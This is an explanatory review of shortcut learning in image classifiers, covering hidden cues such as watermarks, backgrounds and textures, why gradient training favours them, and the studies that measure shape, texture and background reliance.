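# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: hidden visual cues and the limits of pixel robustness

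## What is a shortcut, and when is a visual cue hidden?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". Instead of writing the program's rule by hand, developers collect many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. Shortcut learning happens when the resulting rule relies on a cue that merely accompanies the label in those pictures. The rule works on similar pictures but fails when the cue no longer accompanies the label. The cue may be easy to see, such as water behind a bird, or it may be a pattern in the pixels that nobody can see.

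*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case in which a classifier relied on a source tag to recognise some pictures of horses. The pictures came from Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs used to compare classifiers. The team computed attribution maps, which score each region of a picture by its estimated influence on the classifier's answer. On some horse pictures, the high scores fell on a small source tag with copyright information in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. The classifier stopped answering "horse" when the team cut the tag out, and its answer for a picture of a sports car changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it. The organisers had gathered the pictures automatically from the photo site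 Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

The classifier was a Fisher vector model rather than a deep neural network. This older design summarises small local patterns of light and dark and applies a linear rule to the summary. A deep network in the same study gave virtually the same answer with or without the tag.

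### Why training and testing leave the rule open

For a picture x with label y, a loss function gives a number that is large when the classifier answers wrongly. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, θ, to lower the average loss over the training pictures. This procedure is usually called empirical risk minimisation, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe it as standard in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The average loss contains no definition of a horse. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) say that developers have an ideal function in mind but cannot state it exactly, so they settle for one of the infinitely many functions that fit the examples. Which of these functions training tends to reach depends on the data, the network and the procedure.

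Developers then test the classifier on pictures they held back. Usually they shuffle the whole collection and split it at random, so that test and training pictures come from the same source in the same proportions. Such a test set is called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. It exposes a classifier that has only memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on the tag, because the tag also appears on horse pictures in the test set. On the Pascal test set, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% for horses and the deep network 81.60% in average precision, which measures how reliably horse pictures rank above the rest. Lapuschkin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two.

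The tag alone could not have produced that score, since four in five horse pictures had no tag. When the team clustered the heatmaps, they found that the classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses.

### The definition, and some rats

The usual definition comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of real use. They reach it by narrowing down the set of all possible decision rules:

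- The widest set includes rules that do not even work on the training pictures, such as "call it a horse if any pixel is brown".
- Some rules get the training pictures right. Pure memorisation is among them.
- Fewer rules also get an i.i.d. test set right, and shortcuts belong here.
- The intended rule keeps working on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) pictures as well, meaning pictures that differ systematically from the training data.

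In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, and so would shape, which is what people use. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over the other two cues. However, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

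Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by subtle differences in colour, although rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story is weak evidence about rats because it rests on a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s. *Shortcuts*, a popular account in The Gradient by members of the same team, adds only that the laboratory was in Oxford. The story is still a very good illustration, because every further trial with the same paint would have seemed to confirm that rats see colour.

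### What a 95% cue does to a test score

A high test score can be misleading, because a classifier can reach it using only a shortcut. In a simplified version of the horse tag example, a test set holds 500 horses and 500 cars, and the tag appears on 475 of the horses and 25 of the cars. A classifier that answers "horse" whenever there is a tag and "car" otherwise gets 475 horses and 475 cars right, so it scores 95% with no information about horses. If the tag were instead on half the horses and half the cars, it would match the label only half the time, and the same classifier would score 50%. If the tag were on every car and no horse, the classifier would score 0%.

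Real classifiers usually combine cues. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in a fraction *a* of the test pictures. If a classifier is right on a fraction *p* of those pictures and a fraction *q* of the others, its accuracy is *a*·*p* + (1 − *a*)·*q*. The tag-only classifier has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. The table adds two more invented classifiers. One relies heavily on the tag (*p* = 0.99, *q* = 0.40), and the other ignores it (*p* = *q* = 0.96).

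| Pictures in which tag and label agree | Tag only | Leans on the tag | Ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 96.05% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 69.5% | 96% |
| 0% | 0% | 40% | 96% |

On the i.i.d. test in the first row, the classifier that relies on the tag scores very slightly higher, so a developer who chose by score would pick it.

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and placing them on new backgrounds, so that in training 95% of waterbirds stood against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, which let the researchers measure accuracy on the rare combinations properly. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy, weighted to match the training proportions. Its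 worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst, was 60.0%.

A pure background rule would have scored 0% there, so this network must have used the birds too. One that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after a single pass through the data came much closer to the pure rule, with 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group. (The background misleads in two of the four groups, and the other one may have gone better.)

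### Core and spurious features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it, such as fingers in pictures of band aids. By these definitions, the horse's body is a core feature and the tag is a spurious one.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task, however strong the correlation. The feature becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The copyright tag on the Pascal horse photographs was therefore a spurious feature regardless of the classifier, but it was a shortcut for the Fisher vector classifier and not for the deep network. The paper also distinguishes correlations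 by origin. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so that correlation exists in the world, whereas the link between horses and copyright notices arose from how the organisers gathered their photographs.

Which features are irrelevant depends on what the developer wants. If the task were to label habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird spurious. Researchers also disagree on the criterion. Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang reviewed, 44% objected to correlations that fail on new data, 36% to correlations irrelevant to the task, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to ones a person would not use; a paper could fall into several of these categories. Only 12 papers used "spurious" in the statistical sense of non-causal. Bell and Wang also point out that no rule can hold on every conceivable dataset, so every correlation would be spurious if failing on one dataset were enough. Anyone who says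 a classifier takes a shortcut therefore has to specify the intended task and the change under which the rule should have held.

### When a cue is hidden

Some spurious features are obvious. Anyone who looks at a Waterbirds picture notices the water.

The horse tag was in plain view too, but people noticed it only after a heatmap highlighted it. The deep network in the same study also relied on such a cue. The team had made the pictures square by repeating the pixels at the border, and the network used the resulting plain blue margins as evidence for "aeroplane". The team missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. Automatic clustering revealed it, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

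A hidden cue influences the model, but people cannot locate or name it in the picture even after such a warning. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) contrasts visible cues such as backgrounds, textures and watermarks with metadata traces, the faint marks that a camera, its settings or file compression leave in the pixels. An earlier paper, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), found that such traces influence encoders, the pretrained networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use. Medical images contain both kinds of cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) distinguishes surgical skin markings and chest drains from the signals of sex and race that Alzheimer's classifiers can exploit in brain scans but people cannot interpret by eye.

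Whether a cue is hidden depends on who is looking and with what tools, so there is no sharp border between hidden and visible cues. A forensic analyst may well recognise compression marks that a layperson would miss.

A cue can also be hidden without being spurious. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe nonrobust features, patterns that predict the label well but are incomprehensible to people and brittle, meaning that a tiny, deliberately chosen pixel change can turn them into evidence for another class. If such a pattern came from the fine structure of a horse's coat, it would be hidden but still part of the horse. To establish a hidden shortcut, one therefore has to show that the model uses a hidden cue, that the cue is incidental to the label, and that the model fails when the cue no longer matches the label.

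### Pixel changes and pixel robustness

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Shortcuts fail when a shift changes the link between cue and label. A shift that doesn't change this link, such as slightly dimmer light in every picture, need not affect the tag rule.

Much research on robustness studies pixel changes that leave a picture's content unchanged. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) assembled 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths, and measured classifiers' average performance across them.

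An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a worst case: the change an attacker computes to cause the most error in a particular classifier, within a perturbation budget ε. An ℓ∞ budget caps the largest single change, so with ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, every pixel value may move by up to eight steps. An ℓ2 budget caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares, so a few large changes can use as much of the budget as many small ones.

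Adversarial training puts such changes into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss, E the average over pictures and S the set of changes δ that the budget allows. The inner step looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most on a given picture. The outer step adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered picture. If the loss ends up small for every allowed change, no allowed change can fool the classifier, but the guarantee stops at the edge of S.

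A model has pixel robustness when its predictions stay stable under corruptions or under small worst-case changes. Neither kind of stability clearly prevents a model from relying on the horse tag. Moderate noise leaves the tag legible, and changing each pixel by up to eight brightness steps will not erase high-contrast lettering. In adversarial training, the altered pictures would still pair the tag with the label "horse". So a robust classifier might still label a sports car as a horse if the picture contains the tag. The effect on fainter cues is harder to predict, because the allowed changes may be large enough to erase them.

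That leaves two claims to test. The first is that image classifiers decide partly on hidden cues, which nobody looking at the picture can point to. The second is that pixel robustness does not rule this out, so a model can withstand noise, blur and small worst-case changes and still depend on such a cue.

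## Why does training settle on shortcuts?

A classifier can lower its average loss by using any cue that correlates with the label, even one unrelated to what the label means. Suppose half the training pictures show horses and half show cars, and a tag in each picture matches the label 90% of the time. With the usual logarithmic loss, a classifier that always gives each label a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. A classifier that uses only the tag, and gives the label it suggests a probability of 90%, has an average loss of 0.33.

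Sometimes even the best possible classifier for the training data would follow the tag. If blur and odd angles mean that the animal's shape gives the right answer in only 85% of pictures, while the tag gives it in 95%, the tag is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. The odds that the tag is right are 19 to 1, compared with about 6 to 1 for the shape.

It is harder to explain why classifiers use a cue they do not need. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out that the bird in a Waterbirds picture determines the label. A classifier could therefore reach zero error without using the background, but networks trained on such data still rely on it.

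### From simplicity to availability

An early answer was that training finds simple rules first. Researchers had mostly seen this simplicity bias as a virtue, since it helps explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that it can also lead networks to ignore other useful cues. They stacked a handwritten digit and a small photograph in each picture, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures did not change their answers, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

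The team also built artificial data and measured each feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces its decision boundary needed. The simplest feature needed one piece but predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the others needed six pieces and were always correct. Networks scored about 95% and did not use the six-piece features, though they learned them easily once the team removed the simple one. Adversarial training on similar data did not make networks use the complex features either.

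A feature can be easy to use because it is large or strong, not only because it is simple. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

The researchers generated artificial data so that they could set predictivity and availability independently. Each example began as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, drawn from bell curves whose centres depended on the label. Moving the centres further apart raised predictivity. The researchers then spread each number over 100 input values and multiplied it by an amplification factor to raise availability. After training a network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations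 of the two features and compared its classifications with those of the statistically best classifier. Because both features were imperfect, some reliance on the shortcut was correct, so they counted only the excess as shortcut bias.

When the shortcut and the core feature were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was amplified. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, while linear models showed little.

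Hermann and colleagues found similar results with images. They drew a circle and a square, with each shape's colour carrying one of the two features. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. The team suggests that backgrounds and textures influence classifiers partly because of the area they cover. On the Waterbirds dataset, a network did better on birds against the wrong background when the team enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

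Their theory approximates a very wide two-layer network by a neural tangent kernel, a simpler mathematical model of how such a network learns. Each feature has an amplification *a* and a distance μ between its bell curves and zero, which grows with predictivity. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*·μ. If two features are equally predictive, the output is therefore more sensitive to the more amplified one, and enough amplification can make up for lower predictivity. In a linear network, the sensitivities are equal. The result indicates the direction of the bias but little about its size, because the proof uses several approximations and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the team's sensitivity measure.

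### The first gradient step

A linear model that is unbiased in this sense can still depend almost entirely on a shortcut early in training. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The core feature always matches the label but has an amplitude of only 0.1, so x_c = 0.1·*y*. The spurious feature has an amplitude of 1 and matches in 90% of pictures, so x_s equals *y* in those and −*y* in the rest. The model computes

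f = w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s,

answers with the sign of f, and starts with both weights at zero. The loss on a picture is ln(1 + e^(−*y*·f)). While f is zero, every picture has the same influence, and a gradient step of size η changes each weight by η/2 times the average of *y* times the feature:

- w_c = (η/2) · 0.1 = 0.05η
- w_s = (η/2) · (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4η

The spurious weight is eight times as large as the core weight, and it multiplies a feature that is ten times as large. The core feature now contributes 0.05η · 0.1 = 0.005η to the output, and the spurious feature contributes 0.4η · 1 = 0.4η, which is 80 times as much. The model therefore misclassifies every picture in which the two features disagree, even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

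Nagarajan and colleagues derive the same first push for a cue of amplitude B that matches in a share *p* of the examples. The push is proportional to (2*p* − 1)·B, so it is zero when the cue matches half the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a very similar condition for a simplified neural network, with α in the role of *p*. The spurious feature grows faster than the core feature at first if (2α − 1) times its strength exceeds the core feature's strength. In the example, these two values are 0.8 and 0.1.

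A feature's contribution after the first step grows with the square of its amplitude, and for a pattern spread over many pixels, the squares add up. A pattern that shifts each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01, about two and a half steps on the 0–255 scale, has a total of 10,000 · 0.0001 = 1. This is the same total as the spurious feature in the example, but hardly anyone would see the pattern. Real pictures contain other variation that partly masks such a pattern, and deep networks are not linear. Still, the calculation gives a reason to expect that faint but widespread cues, such as camera traces or patterns at particular spatial frequencies, can be available to a network and invisible to people.

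Nagarajan and colleagues may have found such a cue. They trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs, tinting most of them bluish and a few greenish, independently of the label. When they tinted all the test pictures green, accuracy fell by at least about 20%. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels, which they call a non-visual correlation.

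### When longer training helps

The linear model does recover if training continues. With a step size of 1 and all pictures used at every step, the contributions change roughly as follows.

| Gradient steps | Core feature | Spurious feature | Pictures in which the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.4 | all wrong |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.1 | all wrong |
| about 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | turning point |
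| 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | all right |
| 1,000,000 | 8.7 | 1.1 | all right |

The spurious weight soon stops growing, because the pictures it gets wrong now have a high loss and their gradients oppose further growth. The core weight keeps growing slowly and eventually exceeds it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes the same order in a network trained on coloured digits, where colour dominated early and the digit later.

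The cue's influence fades very slowly, though. For data like these, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the spurious to the core contribution shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, and that a stronger correlation between cue and label slows the decline further. After a million steps in the example, the ratio is still about one eighth. To test this in real networks, they took a balanced set of pictures and duplicated those in which the cue matched the label until matching pictures outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, even though it contained no new pictures.

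### When it does not

This example is unusually simple because the model has only two features to work with. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the 90% match and the tenfold difference in amplitude but added 298 noise inputs and trained on 1,000 examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the linear model classified every training example correctly. On test data in which the cue matched only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

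The model used the cue for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the hundred or so exceptions. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed margin, and using a strong cue plus some memorised noise takes smaller weights than using a weak core feature. More training only brings the model closer to that solution. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related problem without added noise. In their digit and photograph data, the more pictures a classifier fitted with core features, the larger the weights it needed. It could therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the majority and core features only for the exceptions.

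In nonlinear networks, learning the shortcut can also hinder learning of the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network with three relevant inputs. The core feature is whether the first two inputs differ, which determines the label, so neither input predicts the label alone. The third input is the shortcut. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples produce almost no gradient, and the network stops learning the core feature.

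Whether the network recovers depends on the share of training examples that are exceptions to the shortcut. If that share shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the exceptions also tends to zero, even if the network trains for as long as it would need to learn the core feature without a shortcut present. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, several units learned the core feature after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. This second result is supported by the simulations and an idealised calculation for one unit, not by a full proof.

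More data can help training avoid a shortcut when more steps on the same data do not. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed for the rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. In an invented example, a tag rule takes 100 bits and an error-free shape rule takes 1,000. If the tag matches the label in 90% of pictures, correcting the tag rule's errors takes about 0.47 bits per picture, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description only when there are more than about 1,900 pictures.

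On coloured digits, networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew. Across all the team's settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Some settings also included a small pattern in the last column of pixels, which predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but a network had to memorise many such patterns to use this cue. With enough data, networks switched from shape to those patterns. A large training set may therefore remove a simple shortcut but make a complicated one worth learning, so scale alone may not get rid of hidden cues.

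### Does it matter when the cue is reliable?

If models learn shortcuts early in training, making the cue unreliable at that stage might prevent them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by adding textures to pictures and varying how often the texture matched the object's label. They then measured accuracy on conflict pictures, in which the object and texture belonged to different classes.

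The first experiment used four shapes and four textures. A small convolutional network with normal training scored 89.4% on pictures that kept the training correlation between shape and texture, and 5.6% on conflict pictures, which broke it. When training began with random textures, the scores were 87.7% and 81.2%. In the second experiment, networks first learned handwritten digits with textures that matched the label at a set rate. They then trained for one more pass on data in which texture strongly predicted the label. Accuracy on conflict pictures was 63.3% if the texture had matched 25% of the time in the first phase, and 3.2% if it had always matched. A small attention-based network scored higher under the same two conditions, at 95.4% and 48.0%.

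The third experiment used handwritten digits again, and the fourth used photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the third and in one part of the fourth, Park and colleagues kept pretrained encoders and other representations fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. Raising the match rate from 10%, which is chance, to 100% cut conflict accuracy from 58.9% to 0.5% on digits and from 56.9% to 11.4% on photographs. Degrading the training photographs did not protect against the shortcut when the texture still matched every time, and conflict accuracy was 5.6%.

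These effects are large, but they are little evidence about timing because the simple classifier had only one phase of training. In a better test, the team trained two whole networks on the photographs and then continued training them on data rich in the shortcut. The table gives average conflict accuracy.

| Texture matches label in early training | Before shortcut-rich training | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
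|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good start helped, but one pass through biased data erased nearly all of the benefit. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep the cue unreliable throughout later training. They limit their claims to controlled tests because the textures were artificial, with one per class, and a natural cue may be fainter, take many forms or be hard to separate from the object.

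### Data, architecture or training history?

Researchers disagree about the main cause, partly because each team varied a different factor. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the data. In their simple tasks, linear models stop relying on the cue once the imbalances that the correlation creates are removed. Puli and colleagues blame the loss and the way gradient descent minimises it, since a solution without the shortcut existed. When they changed the loss to favour equal margins on all examples, models relied less on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks.

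Hermann and colleagues see the bias as inherent in deep nonlinear architectures. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, also point to architecture, specifically the activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output and which developers can change. On pictures that combined a digit with a photograph, a ReLU network used only the digit. By tuning the activation function, the team could steer networks towards either part. But when training went on long enough, the networks returned mainly to simple features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also raises the possibility that training to a very small loss strengthens the bias.

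Park and colleagues' case for training history seems the weakest of the four, because later data quickly overwrote the early advantage. The data seem to be the necessary factor, because training doesn't favor a cue unless it matches the label more often than chance. The network and the loss then help determine which of the available correlations it uses, and how heavily. How much each matters on ordinary photographs is still unclear, since most of this evidence comes from artificial data or pictures with a planted cue.

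## Do classifiers recognise objects by shape, texture or background?

Researchers do not plant the cues in ordinary photographs, so to find out which ones a trained classifier uses, they have to alter the test pictures and see how its answers change. Most of these studies use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many researchers assumed that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, and so recognise a cat roughly as people do.

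### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption by showing convolutional networks (CNNs) pictures whose shape and texture came from different categories. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the main test classified correctly.

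The team then used style transfer to merge the pictures in pairs. This technique adjusts the pixels of a new picture until a separate network's responses to it meet two conditions. The responses at each location must resemble those to the cat, and the pattern of which filters respond together, averaged over the whole picture, must resemble that for the elephant skin. Averaging discards position, so the wrinkles carry over but the elephant's outline mostly does not. The team made 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures.

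A classifier's shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network assigns 200 pictures to their shape category, 600 to their texture category and 480 to neither, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the calculation leaves out the 480.

People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%.

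The preference depended on the training data. The team trained a ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. The network's shape bias rose to 81%.

Texture is often a core feature because it is part of the object, as wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant. A classifier that relies more on texture than on shape recognises objects differently from people, but this reliance is a shortcut only if the developer wanted the classifier to still work when the texture changes.

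### Removing one cue at a time

Classifiers may favour texture in cue-conflict images simply because it covers more of the picture. Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, while the shape occupies only part of the frame. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a direct test of this, in which the background was faded to white and then gradually restored. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of visible texture.

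Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that the texture pictures carried colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may have been based on those instead. They add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy a classifier keeps. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

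- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which gives tiles about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine surface detail but mostly keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

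Twenty people took the same test. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose its category from an alphabetical list of names instead of from icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
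| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed and almost three quarters when the small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. With a modern training procedure, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy on the shuffled tiles. The CLIP model, trained on captioned pictures, came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet was closest.

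The columns are hard to compare with one another, though, because the alterations differ in strength. By the team's measures, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape signal, while the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture signal. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape might have reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by far more than a fifth. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons down a column are safer, since people and networks saw the same alteration.

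Even so, the result counts against the idea that ResNet-50 uses only texture, because moving a tile does not change its texture. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet class among its five best guesses for 70% of photographs, so local detail is enough for many ImageNet pictures. Part of the dispute may be about the definition of texture, since it is debatable whether a few whiskers on a patch of fur count as texture or as local shape.

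Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on other kinds of images, with five datasets for each field. On ordinary photographs, disrupting shape lowered accuracy the most. On satellite and aerial images, smoothing away texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five datasets, perhaps because a field or a housing estate looks more like a pattern than an object. Removing colour also lowered accuracy on these images. Results varied more across the medical datasets. Most of the medical classifiers depended heavily on colour, except the one for chest X-rays, which are grey. Weakening texture reduced accuracy moderately for tissue and blood cells but only a little for retinas and skin. The same architecture used different cues in different fields, which fits the view that the training data largely determine which cues a network learns.

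### What the shape score leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape bias score. A network that recognises the shape in 80% of pictures and the texture in 20% has a shape bias of 80%, but so does one that recognises the shape in 8% and the texture in 2%. A rising score may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising texture.

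Their second objection is that the test allows only some of the labels as answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test can record "cat" because "rabbit" isn't on the list. With all labels allowed, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the correct shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict pictures and the correct texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape bias is 40% with the restricted list and 16% with all labels, so allowing all labels makes the preference for texture look stronger.

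The low percentages also suggest that many of the pictures are hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues noted in a footnote. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the cue-conflict pictures, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

The replacement dataset has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. People can recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each test picture isolates either shape or texture. A network's score for each cue is the average of 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label, so a first place counts as 1 and a second place as one half. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the shape and texture scores. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared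 with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

The two figures measure different things. In the new test the cues never conflict, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, using classes that the team chose because one cue was distinctive. A network could recognise both cues equally well and still follow the texture when they conflict. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that its results matched what they expected of various training methods, which is weak evidence that it is right.

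Standard ImageNet networks from before 2019 did usually follow the texture in these pictures, whereas people usually followed the shape, even if the icons exaggerated the difference. But the broader claim that convolutional networks inherently recognise objects by texture doesn't hold up. Retraining on painted photographs had already shown that the preference could change, and Burgert and colleagues' results make it unlikely that texture alone explains how these networks classify ordinary photographs.

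### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are a clearer case of a spurious feature, because the grass behind a dog is not part of the dog. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 to measure how much classifiers use backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures in each. They then cut out the objects with an automatic tool and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

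The background gap is a classifier's accuracy on one version of the test set, Mixed-Same, minus its accuracy on another, Mixed-Rand. Mixed-Same replaces each picture's background with one from another picture of the same class, so a dog gets another dog's background. Mixed-Rand uses the background from a picture of a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 percentage points. It scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs, but comparing that score with Mixed-Rand would overstate the effect of the background, because cutting and pasting caused some of the drop.

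The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference, and neither ImageNet's larger number of photographs nor its finer classes seemed to be the cause.

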